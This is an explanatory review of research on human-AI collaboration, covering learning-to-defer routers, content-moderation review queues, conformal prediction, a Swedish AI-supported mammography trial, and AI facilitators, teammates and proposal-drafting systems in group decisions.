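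The physicians in the diagnosis trial could also converse with the AI, but they didn't outperform it. The difference in ability between physicians and AI was no larger than the difference between people and GPT-4o in ChatBench, where people working with the model did outperform the model alone. This may be because Everett and colleagues had already written detailed instructions for getting good diagnoses from GPT-4, which left less for the physicians to draw out. Also, of the 43 physicians who received the AI's analysis as a second opinion, 14 submitted what the procedure required and asked the AI nothing more.

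## Dividing cases and subtasks between people and AI

In a conversation, everyone has to examine the case, and in a confirmation tree, the first person does. A clinic that receives more photographs than its dermatologists can examine needs a way to divide them between the dermatologists and an AI system. In deferral, an algorithm called the router does this.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 moles are routine and 20 are unusual. The AI is better at the routine ones and the dermatologist at the unusual ones:

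| | 80 routine moles | 20 unusual moles | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95%, or 76 | 50%, or 10 | 86 |
| Dermatologist alone | 85%, or 68 | 75%, or 15 | 83 |
| Each mole to the party better at its kind | 76 | 15 | 91 |

A real router makes mistakes. Each routine mole sent to the dermatologist lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.10, and each unusual mole left with the AI lowers it by 0.25. If a share *m* of each kind is sent to the wrong one, the clinic gets 91 − *m* × (80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.25) = 91 − 13*m* right. The gain over the AI alone disappears when *m* reaches 5/13, or about 38%. Tossing a coin for each mole would give 84.5, which is fewer than the AI gets right alone.

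A router may make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If it sends every unusual mole to the dermatologist, it could also send 50 of the 80 routine ones before the gain disappeared, but the dermatologist would then see 70 moles instead of 20.

### Training the router

An AI can pass the cases where it is least confident to a person. In this older approach, known as rejection learning, every pass carries the same fixed penalty, whoever receives the case. The AI may therefore pass on cases that the person would handle even worse. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of melanomas that lack pigment. If an AI is bad at recognising these but the doctor is even worse, the AI should answer despite its uncertainty.

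Their alternative, learning to defer, replaces the fixed penalty with the person's own loss. Over a set of training cases, the system minimises the sum of

(1 − *s*) × (the AI's loss) + *s* × (the person's loss),

where *s* is 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if the AI answers. Madras and colleagues trained such systems in two ways. One adds a pair of cut-offs to an existing classifier, which passes on any case whose score falls between them. The other trains a neural network to produce both a diagnosis and a probability of passing, adjusting both by gradient descent (many small changes that each reduce the loss).

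Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove what the best rule is when all errors count equally:

1. Estimate the probability of each diagnosis from the photograph. The highest of these is the AI's chance of being right.
2. Estimate from the same photograph the chance that the person would be right.
3. Send the case to whichever party has the higher chance.

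It is hard to train a system by counting its errors directly, so Mozannar and Sontag use a smoother substitute. They treat "defer" as one more label beside the possible diagnoses. The network divides a total of 1 among all the labels, and for each training case it minimises

−log *p*(correct diagnosis) − [person was right] × log *p*(defer).

The bracket equals 1 if the person got that case right and 0 otherwise, so "defer" gains weight on the kinds of case the person handles well. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the weights become proportional to the true chances. If a mole has a 60% chance of being malignant and the dermatologist has a 75% chance of being right about it, the weights for "malignant", "harmless" and "defer" are in the ratio 60 : 40 : 75. "Defer" has the largest weight, so the system passes the case to the dermatologist.

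Training the classifier and the router together lets the AI specialise. Suppose the AI could raise its accuracy on routine moles from 95% to 97% by letting its accuracy on unusual ones fall from 50% to 30%. Alone, it would then get 83.6 of 100 moles right, down from 86. But with perfect routing, the clinic would get 92.6 right, up from 91. Specialising matters most when the AI has little training data or is too simple to learn everything.

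Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated person whose answers they drew from real people's labels. This person was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system reached 96.3%, with the AI answering 52% of the cases and getting 99.2% of those right. A router that compared separate estimates of the AI's and the person's confidence reached 95.1%, no better than the person alone. It follows that the simulated person was right on about 93% of the pictures that Mozannar and Sontag's system left to them. Pictures that were hard for the AI were therefore somewhat harder for people too, which limits what deferral can gain.

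Dividing cases can also make a system less fair than either party alone. In another experiment by Mozannar and Sontag, a classifier for hateful or offensive tweets wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. The gap was 3 points for a simulated moderator. When a router divided the tweets between the two by comparing confidence, the gap grew to 45 points. Their method did not significantly reduce the gap. Madras and colleagues propose adding a penalty for such gaps to the training objective, which makes sense only if the penalty applies to the whole system's decisions.

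### What the router cannot see

The router has to choose between the person and the AI before the person has looked at the case. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, work out how much information it needs to choose well. It needs to estimate only whether the person is more or less likely than the AI to be right, not the person's exact chance of being right. But if the person's expertise varies with fine differences between cases, the router must track it in the same detail. A router that could do this might have enough information about the person's judgment to make the person unnecessary.

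The problem is worse when the person uses information that the router lacks. Suppose the AI is right about 70% of moles that look a certain way. The dermatologist has known half of these patients for years and is right about 95% of their moles, but only 35% of the others. Since the router has only the photograph, it estimates the dermatologist's chance of being right at 65% and always chooses the AI. A router that also had data on which patients were familiar could send those to the dermatologist and the rest to the AI. It would get (95% + 70%)/2, or 82.5%, right, a gain of 12.5 points that more training on photographs could not provide.

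A rule that combines both parties' answers avoids this problem, because the dermatologist's answer already reflects what they know about the patient. But the dermatologist then has to examine every mole, which takes the time that deferral was meant to save.

The person can also decide when to hand over a case. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement when the person never reviews what the AI then does. For example, if people always book business trips themselves because an AI flight-booking agent doesn't know their company's rules, its designer should stop training it on business trips and improve it on personal ones. People may then use the agent for a different set of trips, so the designer has to adjust it again. In simulations, this process often produced a good agent, but not always the best possible one.

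Finding the best agent is difficult because the designer has to choose the set of situations in which it should do well. With 20 kinds of situation, there are more than a million possible sets. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm solves every large instance in a practical amount of time. They also find efficient methods for some simpler cases, such as when the person's and the AI's information is independent and the best action is a weighted sum of the two.

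Ordinary deferral has the same difficulty. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that finding the best pair of a linear classifier and a deferral rule is NP-hard. A clinic can still find a useful division, but these results mean it usually can't be sure there isn't a better one.

### When reviewers are scarce

The basic method assumes that a person is always available, but social media companies have far too few reviewers for that. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures from Facebook for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. Platforms typically keep posts with low estimated harm, remove those with high estimated harm and send the rest to reviewers.

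Lykouris and Weng argue that such fixed thresholds can waste reviewers' time, because the average harm of a kind of post is a poor guide to how much a review would help. Suppose half the posts of a bland kind do 0.1 points of harm an hour and the other half do 0.1 points of good. Keeping and removing them are equally good on average, so they fall between the thresholds and go to review, but either choice would lose only 0.05 points an hour per post. In a riskier kind, 10% of posts do 6 points of harm an hour and 90% do 1 point of good. Keeping them all loses an average of 0.6 points an hour per post, and removing them all loses 0.9. Because keeping them is better on average, the platform might do so without review, yet a correct review would save 0.6 points an hour, twelve times as much as for the bland kind.

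Fixed thresholds also take no account of how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to a reviewer only if

weight × (loss per hour under the better automatic choice) × (hours the post will circulate) > number of similar posts already waiting.

With a weight of 10 and posts that circulate for 10 hours, the rule admits the riskier kind while fewer than 60 are waiting and the bland kind while fewer than 5 are. The standard for admission therefore rises as the queue grows. Lykouris and Weng prove that the average loss from leaving every post to AI, or every post to people, can grow in proportion to how long posts circulate, while under their rule it grows only with the square root of that time. They measure both losses against a benchmark with the same reviewing capacity and assume that reviewers always judge correctly.

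Deferral also determines what the AI can learn. If people review only the posts that the AI passes to them, it gets no human labels for the posts it handles confidently, so it can't learn from its mistakes on them. One version of the algorithm therefore sends some posts to reviewers mainly to get labels, with no more than one of these posts awaiting review at a time.

Newer work relaxes other assumptions. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a language model passes cases to experts who have a queue, and learns the right answer to a case only after an expert has handled it. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) covers settings where the system must learn who is good at what while keeping within each party's long-run capacity. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the person's accuracy change with the work they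 have already done, and sets both a minimum and a maximum workload. In the clinic, if the dermatologist's accuracy on unusual moles drops from 75% to 50% by evening, they are no longer better than the AI, and the router should stop passing those cases on.

### Narrowing the options

An AI can also rule out some answers and leave the rest to a person. One way to do this uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for producing sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen frequency:

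1. Take past cases with known diagnoses and record the score that the AI gave to each correct diagnosis.
2. Find the cut-off that, say, 95% of those scores reach.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score reaches the cut-off.

If new patients resemble the earlier ones, about 95% of the lists will contain the correct diagnosis. The dermatologist must choose from the list, whereas people can ignore ordinary advice and often do. A dermatologist whose first idea is not on the list has to think again, but doesn't have to decide how far to trust the AI.

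The length of the list affects accuracy. Suppose the dermatologist alone names the right diagnosis 75% of the time. If 95% of the lists contain the right diagnosis and the dermatologist picks it from those lists 88% of the time, accuracy rises to about 84%. With shorter lists, the dermatologist might pick the right diagnosis 96% of the time when it is listed, but if only 80% of the lists contained it, accuracy would fall to about 77%. The AI makes the whole decision if the list has only one entry, and the dermatologist does if it includes every diagnosis.

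*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that restricting people to such a list made them more accurate at labelling images. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the method to several people by selecting some of them for each case and having each one choose from the list.

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) applied the same principle to a series of decisions. In their experiment, 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. An AI agent reduced the actions available at each step, and a learning algorithm adjusted how much choice players kept. Players with this support did about 30% better than players without it and over 2% better than the AI agent alone. The margin over the AI is small, but combinations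 usually do worse than the AI when, as here, the AI is much better than unaided people. Narrowing may have worked because it removed the players' worst options while still letting them correct some of the AI's choices.

### Dividing the work on one case

When an AI defers to a dermatologist on a single mole, it is delegating that case. Over the whole caseload, however, the division of cases depends on what both the AI and the dermatologist are good at, and is meant to improve their combined accuracy. An AI that gives up accuracy on unusual moles because a dermatologist will handle them is cooperating in a limited sense, although only the AI adapts to the other.

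When people and AI divide the subtasks of a single case, every outcome depends on both. Suppose diagnosing a scan takes two steps, finding the suspicious spot and interpreting it. The AI succeeds at 95% of the searches and 80% of the interpretations, and a radiologist at 85% and 90%. If success at the two steps is independent, the AI alone gets 76% of scans right and the radiologist alone 76.5%. With the AI searching and the radiologist interpreting, they get 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% right. If these rates were the same for every kind of scan, deferral would achieve almost nothing here, because neither party would be clearly better at any kind.

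Engineers have long divided work in this way. Greenwood and colleagues mention function allocation, a qualitative procedure from human factors research for deciding which tasks in a system to automate. *AutoAnalysis*, the newer of the two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues, tentatively supports this approach. Its weakness is that a mistake in an early step carries over into later ones. If the radiologist looks only where the AI points, nobody finds a tumour that the AI overlooked.

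### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women tested a division of work that combined several of these ideas. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. For a randomly chosen half of the women, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

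The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with risk scores of 8 or more. Radiologists looked at the images first without the marks and then with them, so they did not leave the search to the AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they gave radiologists the risk score from the start because they expected it to lead to fewer false alarms on low-risk images and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones.

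The final results in the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the counts come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
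| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The saving in labour is the clearest result. The number of readings fell by 44% in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, and by the same proportion in the whole trial. Lång and colleagues estimate that the interim reduction alone would save 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

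The effect on health is less certain. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, tend to be more dangerous. They were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance (ratio 0.88, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial did meet its goal of showing that AI would not raise their rate by more than 20%.

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found. With AI, that was 338 out of 420, and the other 82 were interval cancers. Sensitivity can rise without any fall in interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Some of these may be dangerous tumours that radiologists caught a round early, and others may never have caused harm. Of the additional cancers,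 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, which means they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds would help show how many were worth finding.

The trial compared a whole procedure with ordinary screening, so it can't separate the effect of the marks from the effects of the scores or the single readings. It also doesn't test complementarity, because nobody measured how the AI would have done alone. Radiologists at one centre, most of them experienced, read all the images with one AI system. Other ways of dividing the work have also done well. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites another Swedish study, in which one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

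Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman, and the AI only directed their attention. Under full deferral, the AI would decide some cases alone. In the interim data, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, compared with 208 among the 2,875 women with a score of 10. Leaving scores of 1 to 7 to the AI would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings, but would have missed those six cancers. Radiologists would also have been unable to act on information that isn't in the images. About a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms that the women had reported themselves, such as a lump.

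## AI systems in group discussions

People in groups often do not share facts that only they know, such as a lump that a patient has noticed, so those facts cannot affect the group's decision. Psychologists study this problem with hidden profile tasks, in which a group can find the best option only if its members share facts that each holds privately.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), three people choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate has ten ratings, for qualities such as publications and teaching, and the best candidate has the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, all three members see the same four ratings, and each member also sees two that the others do not.

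| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Everyone, from the shared ratings alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All three members, if they share everything | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member initially prefers a different candidate, and a group that discussed only the shared ratings would choose candidate C. Candidate A ranks first only when the members combine what they know.

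Part of the difficulty is that a private fact, known to only one member, has fewer chances to come up. If everyone who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others, a fact that all three members of a group know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, but a private fact comes up only 40% of the time. In a group of five, the probability for a fact everyone knows rises to 92%, while a private fact stays at 40%. Private facts are also easier to dismiss once mentioned. According to research that Córdova and colleagues cite, people discount information that conflicts with their first preference and find information more persuasive when others confirm it, which nobody can do for a fact only one person knows. Groups also lose private facts when a member stays quiet, when there is too much to keep track of, or when everybody settles on an early favourite.

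An AI system could take several roles in a group discussion. A facilitator manages the conversation, for example by summarising it, without judging the options. A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group is about to choose. A fellow member contributes facts and opinions. A private assistant sends one member messages that the others can't see.

### A facilitator that did not know the answer

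Córdova and colleagues randomly assigned 138 groups of three strangers, who met in a text chat, to one of three conditions. In 46 groups there was no facilitator. In another 46, an AI facilitator wrote to the whole group, and in the last 46, each member had a private AI facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. The facilitator worked in a loop:

1. Every ten seconds, the system checks the chat for new messages.
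2. If there is one, GPT-5 reads the transcript and scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment. They are a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's advocate message.
3. If the highest score is above 70, GPT-5 writes that message in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise the system sends nothing.
4. If somebody has posted in the meantime, the system discards the message and starts again. If not, it sends the message.

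Under its instructions, the model scores a nudge higher when somebody has been silent for the last eight to ten lines or has praised a candidate without giving a rating. It scores a devil's advocate message higher when all three members agree quickly without exploring alternatives. It lowers scores if the discussion has just started or the AI has recently made the same kind of intervention.

The facilitator had no access to the ratings, so it did not start with the answer. But the group-wide version had information on which member held which topics, so it could ask member 1 about teaching. It also read the chat, and its summaries listed how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. Since everyone knew that the candidate with the most exceptional ratings was the right choice, a good summary came close to giving the group the answer.

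After at least five minutes of discussion, each member voted separately. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups succeeded (32.6%). With a facilitator that sent private messages, 26 of 46 succeeded (56.5%), and the result was the same when it messaged the whole group. Across both versions combined, facilitation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.7 (95% interval 1.3 to 5.6).

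Because a correct decision had to be unanimous, a facilitator could raise the success rate by helping groups agree, even if it did not help them see who was best. That seems to be most of what happened. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous votes imply the following counts:

| | No facilitator | Private messages | Group-wide messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
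| Unanimous for B or C | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Groups that agreed were right 65% of the time when unaided and 69% when facilitated. Split votes changed more, falling from half of the groups to less than a fifth (last row). This is an improvement for a jury or a committee that must reach consensus. The gain might be smaller where a majority is enough, because some of the split groups may already have had two votes for A.

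An exploratory analysis by Córdova and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They worked out how many members of each group had seen enough information, on their own sheet and in the chat, to identify A as the winner by counting. All three members had seen enough in 15 groups without a facilitator, 12 with private facilitator messages and 19 with group-wide ones. Among the remaining groups, where at least one member had not seen enough, 6 of 31 succeeded without a facilitator, compared with 29 of 61 with one. Some members must have voted for A without having seen the full case for it, perhaps because they trusted a teammate who had.

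The experiment tests augmentation rather than complementarity. An AI that received all three information sheets could have found the answer by counting. A facilitator is useful when members can't or won't hand over what they know, though the one in this experiment still needed to read everything they said.

### Private or group-wide messages

The two versions produced the same number of correct decisions, but the conversations differed somewhat. Unaided groups brought up an average of 1.7 private ratings of candidate A, compared with 2.3 for groups with group-wide messages. Groups with private messages brought up 1.9, but their difference from unaided groups could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for how much they discussed, groups with private messages repeated shared ratings about half as often as unaided groups. The private and group-wide versions did not differ reliably from each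 other on either measure.

Participants preferred the group-wide version, rating it higher on seven of eight questions. The largest difference was in whether they felt they were collaborating with the facilitator. Some people who received private messages disliked that the AI "had different responses for every group member". Nudges may be an exception, since Córdova and colleagues cite earlier research in which private nudges worked better than public ones.

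### More facts without better decisions

A larger experiment had already found that an AI facilitator could get groups to share more facts without improving their decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. They preregistered their main hypothesis and analysis before collecting data. Each group had either no facilitator, a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator.

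Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups with no facilitator, without sending more messages. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 39% of the groups with no facilitator. The AI addressed people by name in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. But the AI-facilitated groups were not clearly better at choosing the best city: 23% of them chose it, compared with 31% of groups with no facilitator, 30% with a human facilitator and 21% with the single message. These differences could be due to chance.

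Groups often mentioned enough facts to identify the best city. If each group had added a point for every favorable fact in its discussion and subtracted one for every unfavorable fact, 63% of the AI's groups would have chosen the best city. One wrong city had an initial advantage because it looked best on every member's own information sheet. Facts about that city were also more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about the best city.

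The gap between the two experiments is too large to put down to chance, and several differences could explain it:

- **Agreement.** In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, all five members reported the same group decision in 254 of 281 groups, so there was little disagreement for a facilitator to resolve. In the hiring task, half of the unaided groups were split.
- **First impressions.** All five members began with information that favored the same wrong city. In the hiring task, the members' information pointed in three directions, and one member began on the right side.
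- **The standard for a good choice.** Córdova and colleagues told people to count exceptional ratings and paid a bonus for the right answer. Choosing a city required people to decide for themselves how much each fact mattered, and the pay was the same either way.
- **The facilitator.** GPT-4o wrote every 90 seconds whether or not the group needed it, in messages averaging 79 words, and never played devil's advocate. It also did not know who held which facts.

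Agreement and first impressions probably matter most. Among groups that agreed without a facilitator, 65% were right in the hiring task, while only 31% of unaided groups chose the best city. The city task was therefore harder, and summaries and nudges do little about this kind of difficulty, because a group may still interpret a new fact in favor of the option everyone already likes. A devil's advocate targets this problem, but Córdova and colleagues did not test theirs on a group that agreed on the wrong answer from the start.

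### An AI as a fellow member

Unlike a facilitator, whose messages are mostly about what other people know, an AI that joins as a peer adds its own opinions and competes with people for attention. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied an AI peer with 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine. The students had 18 minutes to decide in a text chat whether to send a rescue team after a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students. The other 16 had two students and an AI called "Clever Lamarr", which ran on Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

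SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) summarises a study of 16 groups, each with two students and an AI. The AI talked more than either student in every group, but contributed less new information. Students in these groups responded less to what others had said than students in all-student groups did. Their average responsiveness score, which software calculated from how much each message took up earlier ones, was 0.065, compared with 0.098. They also reported less equal influence and a weaker sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27), though the difference in belonging was borderline after correction for multiple tests. Students felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation, but this correlation (−0.52) is based on only 16 groups.

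These differences appeared from the start of the discussion. But the groups with an AI also had one student fewer, and two people may talk differently from three even without an AI. A control condition with two students and no AI would have separated the effect of the AI from that of group size. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the experiment didn't vary how much the AI talked, so it can't establish that the AI's talkativeness caused the harm. The experiment also lacked a strong measure of decision quality.

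Other evidence on participation and belonging is mixed. In the randomised trial *Coordinating Minds*, students in human-only teams reported more mutual learning and more inclusive consideration of ideas than students with an AI teammate. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), however, undisclosed AI teammates changed neither how much people wrote nor how evenly they took part. Effects may also change as people get used to working together. *Out of sync* (2026) followed teams with an AI member for five weeks and found that members' views of their collaboration could improve even when they rated the AI as unhelpful.

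An AI peer can also ask questions instead of filling the chat. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) uses a scenario in which a team must choose a landing zone, and only the ground liaison knows that flooding has covered part of one runway. Google's Gemini 4 Argon initially leaned towards the flooded site. It asked whether anyone had updates, and the liaison answered vaguely. It then asked the liaison directly about runway length, obstacles or anything else, and the liaison reported the flooding. The model passed all six runs of the test. The result shows that a recent model can draw out a hidden fact, but the test does not measure how often doing so would improve the decisions of human teams.

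An AI can influence what people discuss even if they don't regard it as a teammate. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 20 teams solve a puzzle over a video call while a voice assistant played recorded messages at fixed times. Some teams got useful hints and others got misleading or irrelevant ones. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, although 77% of participants did not consider it part of the team. A facilitator can use this effect to bring up a neglected fact, but an irrelevant message also diverts the group.

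Two well-known experiments on teamwork with AI measured the quality or quantity of people's work rather than group decisions. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had 2,234 people make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Teams with an AI produced 50% more ads per worker. Higher output per person is weak evidence that committee members would share their private facts, or that they would choose better after sharing them.

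### An AI that disagrees

An AI can argue against a group without risking its own standing, which makes it an obvious candidate for devil's advocate. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this role by placing 905 people in groups of three, some of which included one or two AI members that posed as people. Each AI was either supportive, encouraging others and building consensus, or contrarian, questioning and opposing others throughout. Groups ranked items for surviving in the cold, discussed a moral dilemma about a self-driving car or invented a film plot.

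In groups with two people and one contrarian AI, people felt 0.67 standard deviations less safe speaking up than in all-human groups. Raters who did not know which groups included an AI scored the discussions with a contrarian AI 0.86 standard deviations lower. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations and had no clear effect on how safe people felt.

But on the survival task, the only one with an expert answer, people improved more after talking with a contrarian AI than after an all-human discussion, by about 0.9 standard deviations. People can therefore learn from a discussion they find unpleasant, and ratings of discussion quality are a poor substitute for checking the answers. The gain was in the rankings individuals made afterwards, not in a group decision. The survival exercise is also well known, so the AI may have known good answers from its training.

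People could barely tell which members were AI. They labelled 31% of AI members and 28% of human members as AI. A group therefore can't protect itself by watching for AI members, and the people who run the discussion have to disclose them.

Córdova and colleagues' devil's advocate was much milder. It objected only when a consensus was forming too quickly, kept to factual differences between candidates, and then stopped. Participants with this facilitator did not report a worse group process than those without one. The facilitator also provided summaries and nudges, so the separate effect of the devil's advocate is unknown. Supporting people who already disagree may be more useful than adding another opponent, and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) explores AI counterarguments and mediation for that purpose.

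### When AI members form the majority

A group with several AI members raises the opposite concern, that people will give in to them. People conform mainly because they treat others' answers as evidence (informational influence) or because they want acceptance (normative influence). In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. Sixty people diagnosed fictional patients from one symptom and the opinions of up to three human or AI clinicians. The symptom and each clinician were right two thirds of the time, so each deserved equal weight.

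Participants gave a weight of 1.41 to their own symptom, 1.00 to each human opinion and 0.87 to each AI opinion, where 1 is the correct weight. If the symptom points to appendicitis and three AI clinicians diagnose something else, the correct probability that the clinicians are right is 80%. At the measured weights, participants would estimate about 70%, or 75% if the clinicians were human. An AI majority therefore influences people considerably, but slightly less than a human majority does and less than the evidence justifies.

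Zhong and colleagues attribute participants' preference for human over AI opinions to normative influence. Participants may instead have doubted that the AI was as accurate as they had been told. In a second study, where the advisors' accuracy varied, this preference disappeared. Interviews in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, fit the normative explanation better. One person who had faced a human majority linked agreeing with it to frustration, while another who had faced an AI that gave reasons cited its arguments.

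The calculation changes if the AI members are copies of one model. Zhong and colleagues told participants that each clinician had independent information. If three copies all drew on the same evidence, their combined opinions would only offset the evidence from the symptom, leaving a probability of 50%, but someone who treated them as independent would still estimate about 70%. A group that includes several AI agents would need to know which of them share a model and what information each has seen.

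### Choosing a design, and what remains untested

Every message from an AI takes some of the group's attention, so the best reason to send one is to bring out something the group would otherwise miss. This favors a facilitator that stays silent by default over a peer that keeps talking. Participants in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment complained that GPT-4o repeated itself, interrupted them and made them feel rushed. Some liked being called on by name, but others found it uncomfortable. A facilitator could post summaries for everyone and send nudges privately, though neither team tested that combination.

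It also seems to help if the AI knows who is likely to hold which facts. In a clinic, it could ask the nurse whether a mole has changed and the dermatologist about its border, instead of inviting general comments. Objections are probably most useful when the group agrees early, and the AI can raise them without opposing everything. These conclusions come from comparing experiments that differed in many ways at once. To find out which differences matter, researchers would need to compare sending the same messages on a fixed schedule with sending them only when a threshold is crossed, and to test summaries, nudges and objections separately.

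The most important missing comparison is with trained human facilitators. Alsobay and colleagues' human facilitators were ordinary participants with brief instructions, and nearly a quarter of them never addressed a member directly. Córdova and colleagues had no human facilitators, which they justify by noting that most groups meet without one. Cost is a large part of the reason, since professionals in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. A shared form might be a cheaper alternative to both human and AI facilitators. In the hiring task, a form on which each member entered their ratings would have revealed the answer.

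Such a form would be less useful to colleagues who know each other, defer to a senior member or have reasons to withhold facts. Both facilitation experiments used strangers with a common goal. Their tasks, unlike disagreements over values, also had a correct answer that the hidden facts could reveal.

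## AI systems that draft proposals for people to vote on

Members of a group that disagrees about lowering the voting age to 16 may know the same things and still want different outcomes. An AI system can't steer them towards a correct answer, as a facilitator can in a hidden profile task, but it can write proposals. In most votes somebody fixes the options beforehand, and a proposal that would have won more support may never reach the ballot. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could keep the status quo or make a clean break with the European Union but could not choose anything in between. A language model can draft such missing options for people to vote on.

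### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It takes its name from the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, designed it to work like a mediator who meets each party privately before proposing terms that all of them might accept. The members of a group, usually five, never talk to each other. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

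1. Each member takes five minutes to write a private opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate statements on the group's behalf.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings to choose what to show the group.
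5. The members rank the statements they see, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the members rank those too.
8. The members choose between the first winner and the best revision.

The process takes about 15 minutes. People's votes decide the winner from among the statements the AI puts on the ballot. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to people's endorsement of the statements. Unfairness could also be hardest to notice at this step. If the reward model inaccurately predicts the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, for example, they may never see the statements they would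 have liked best.

### Why the voting rule matters

The elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins. If none does because the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of wins and rates each chain by its narrowest win. Near-identical statements don't split the vote under this rule, which matters because a language model may write several versions of the same proposal.

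Other rules can choose differently. Suppose five members rate three statements from 1 to 7:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from each of three members | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Rating from each of the other two | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 25 | 20 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 5 | 2 |

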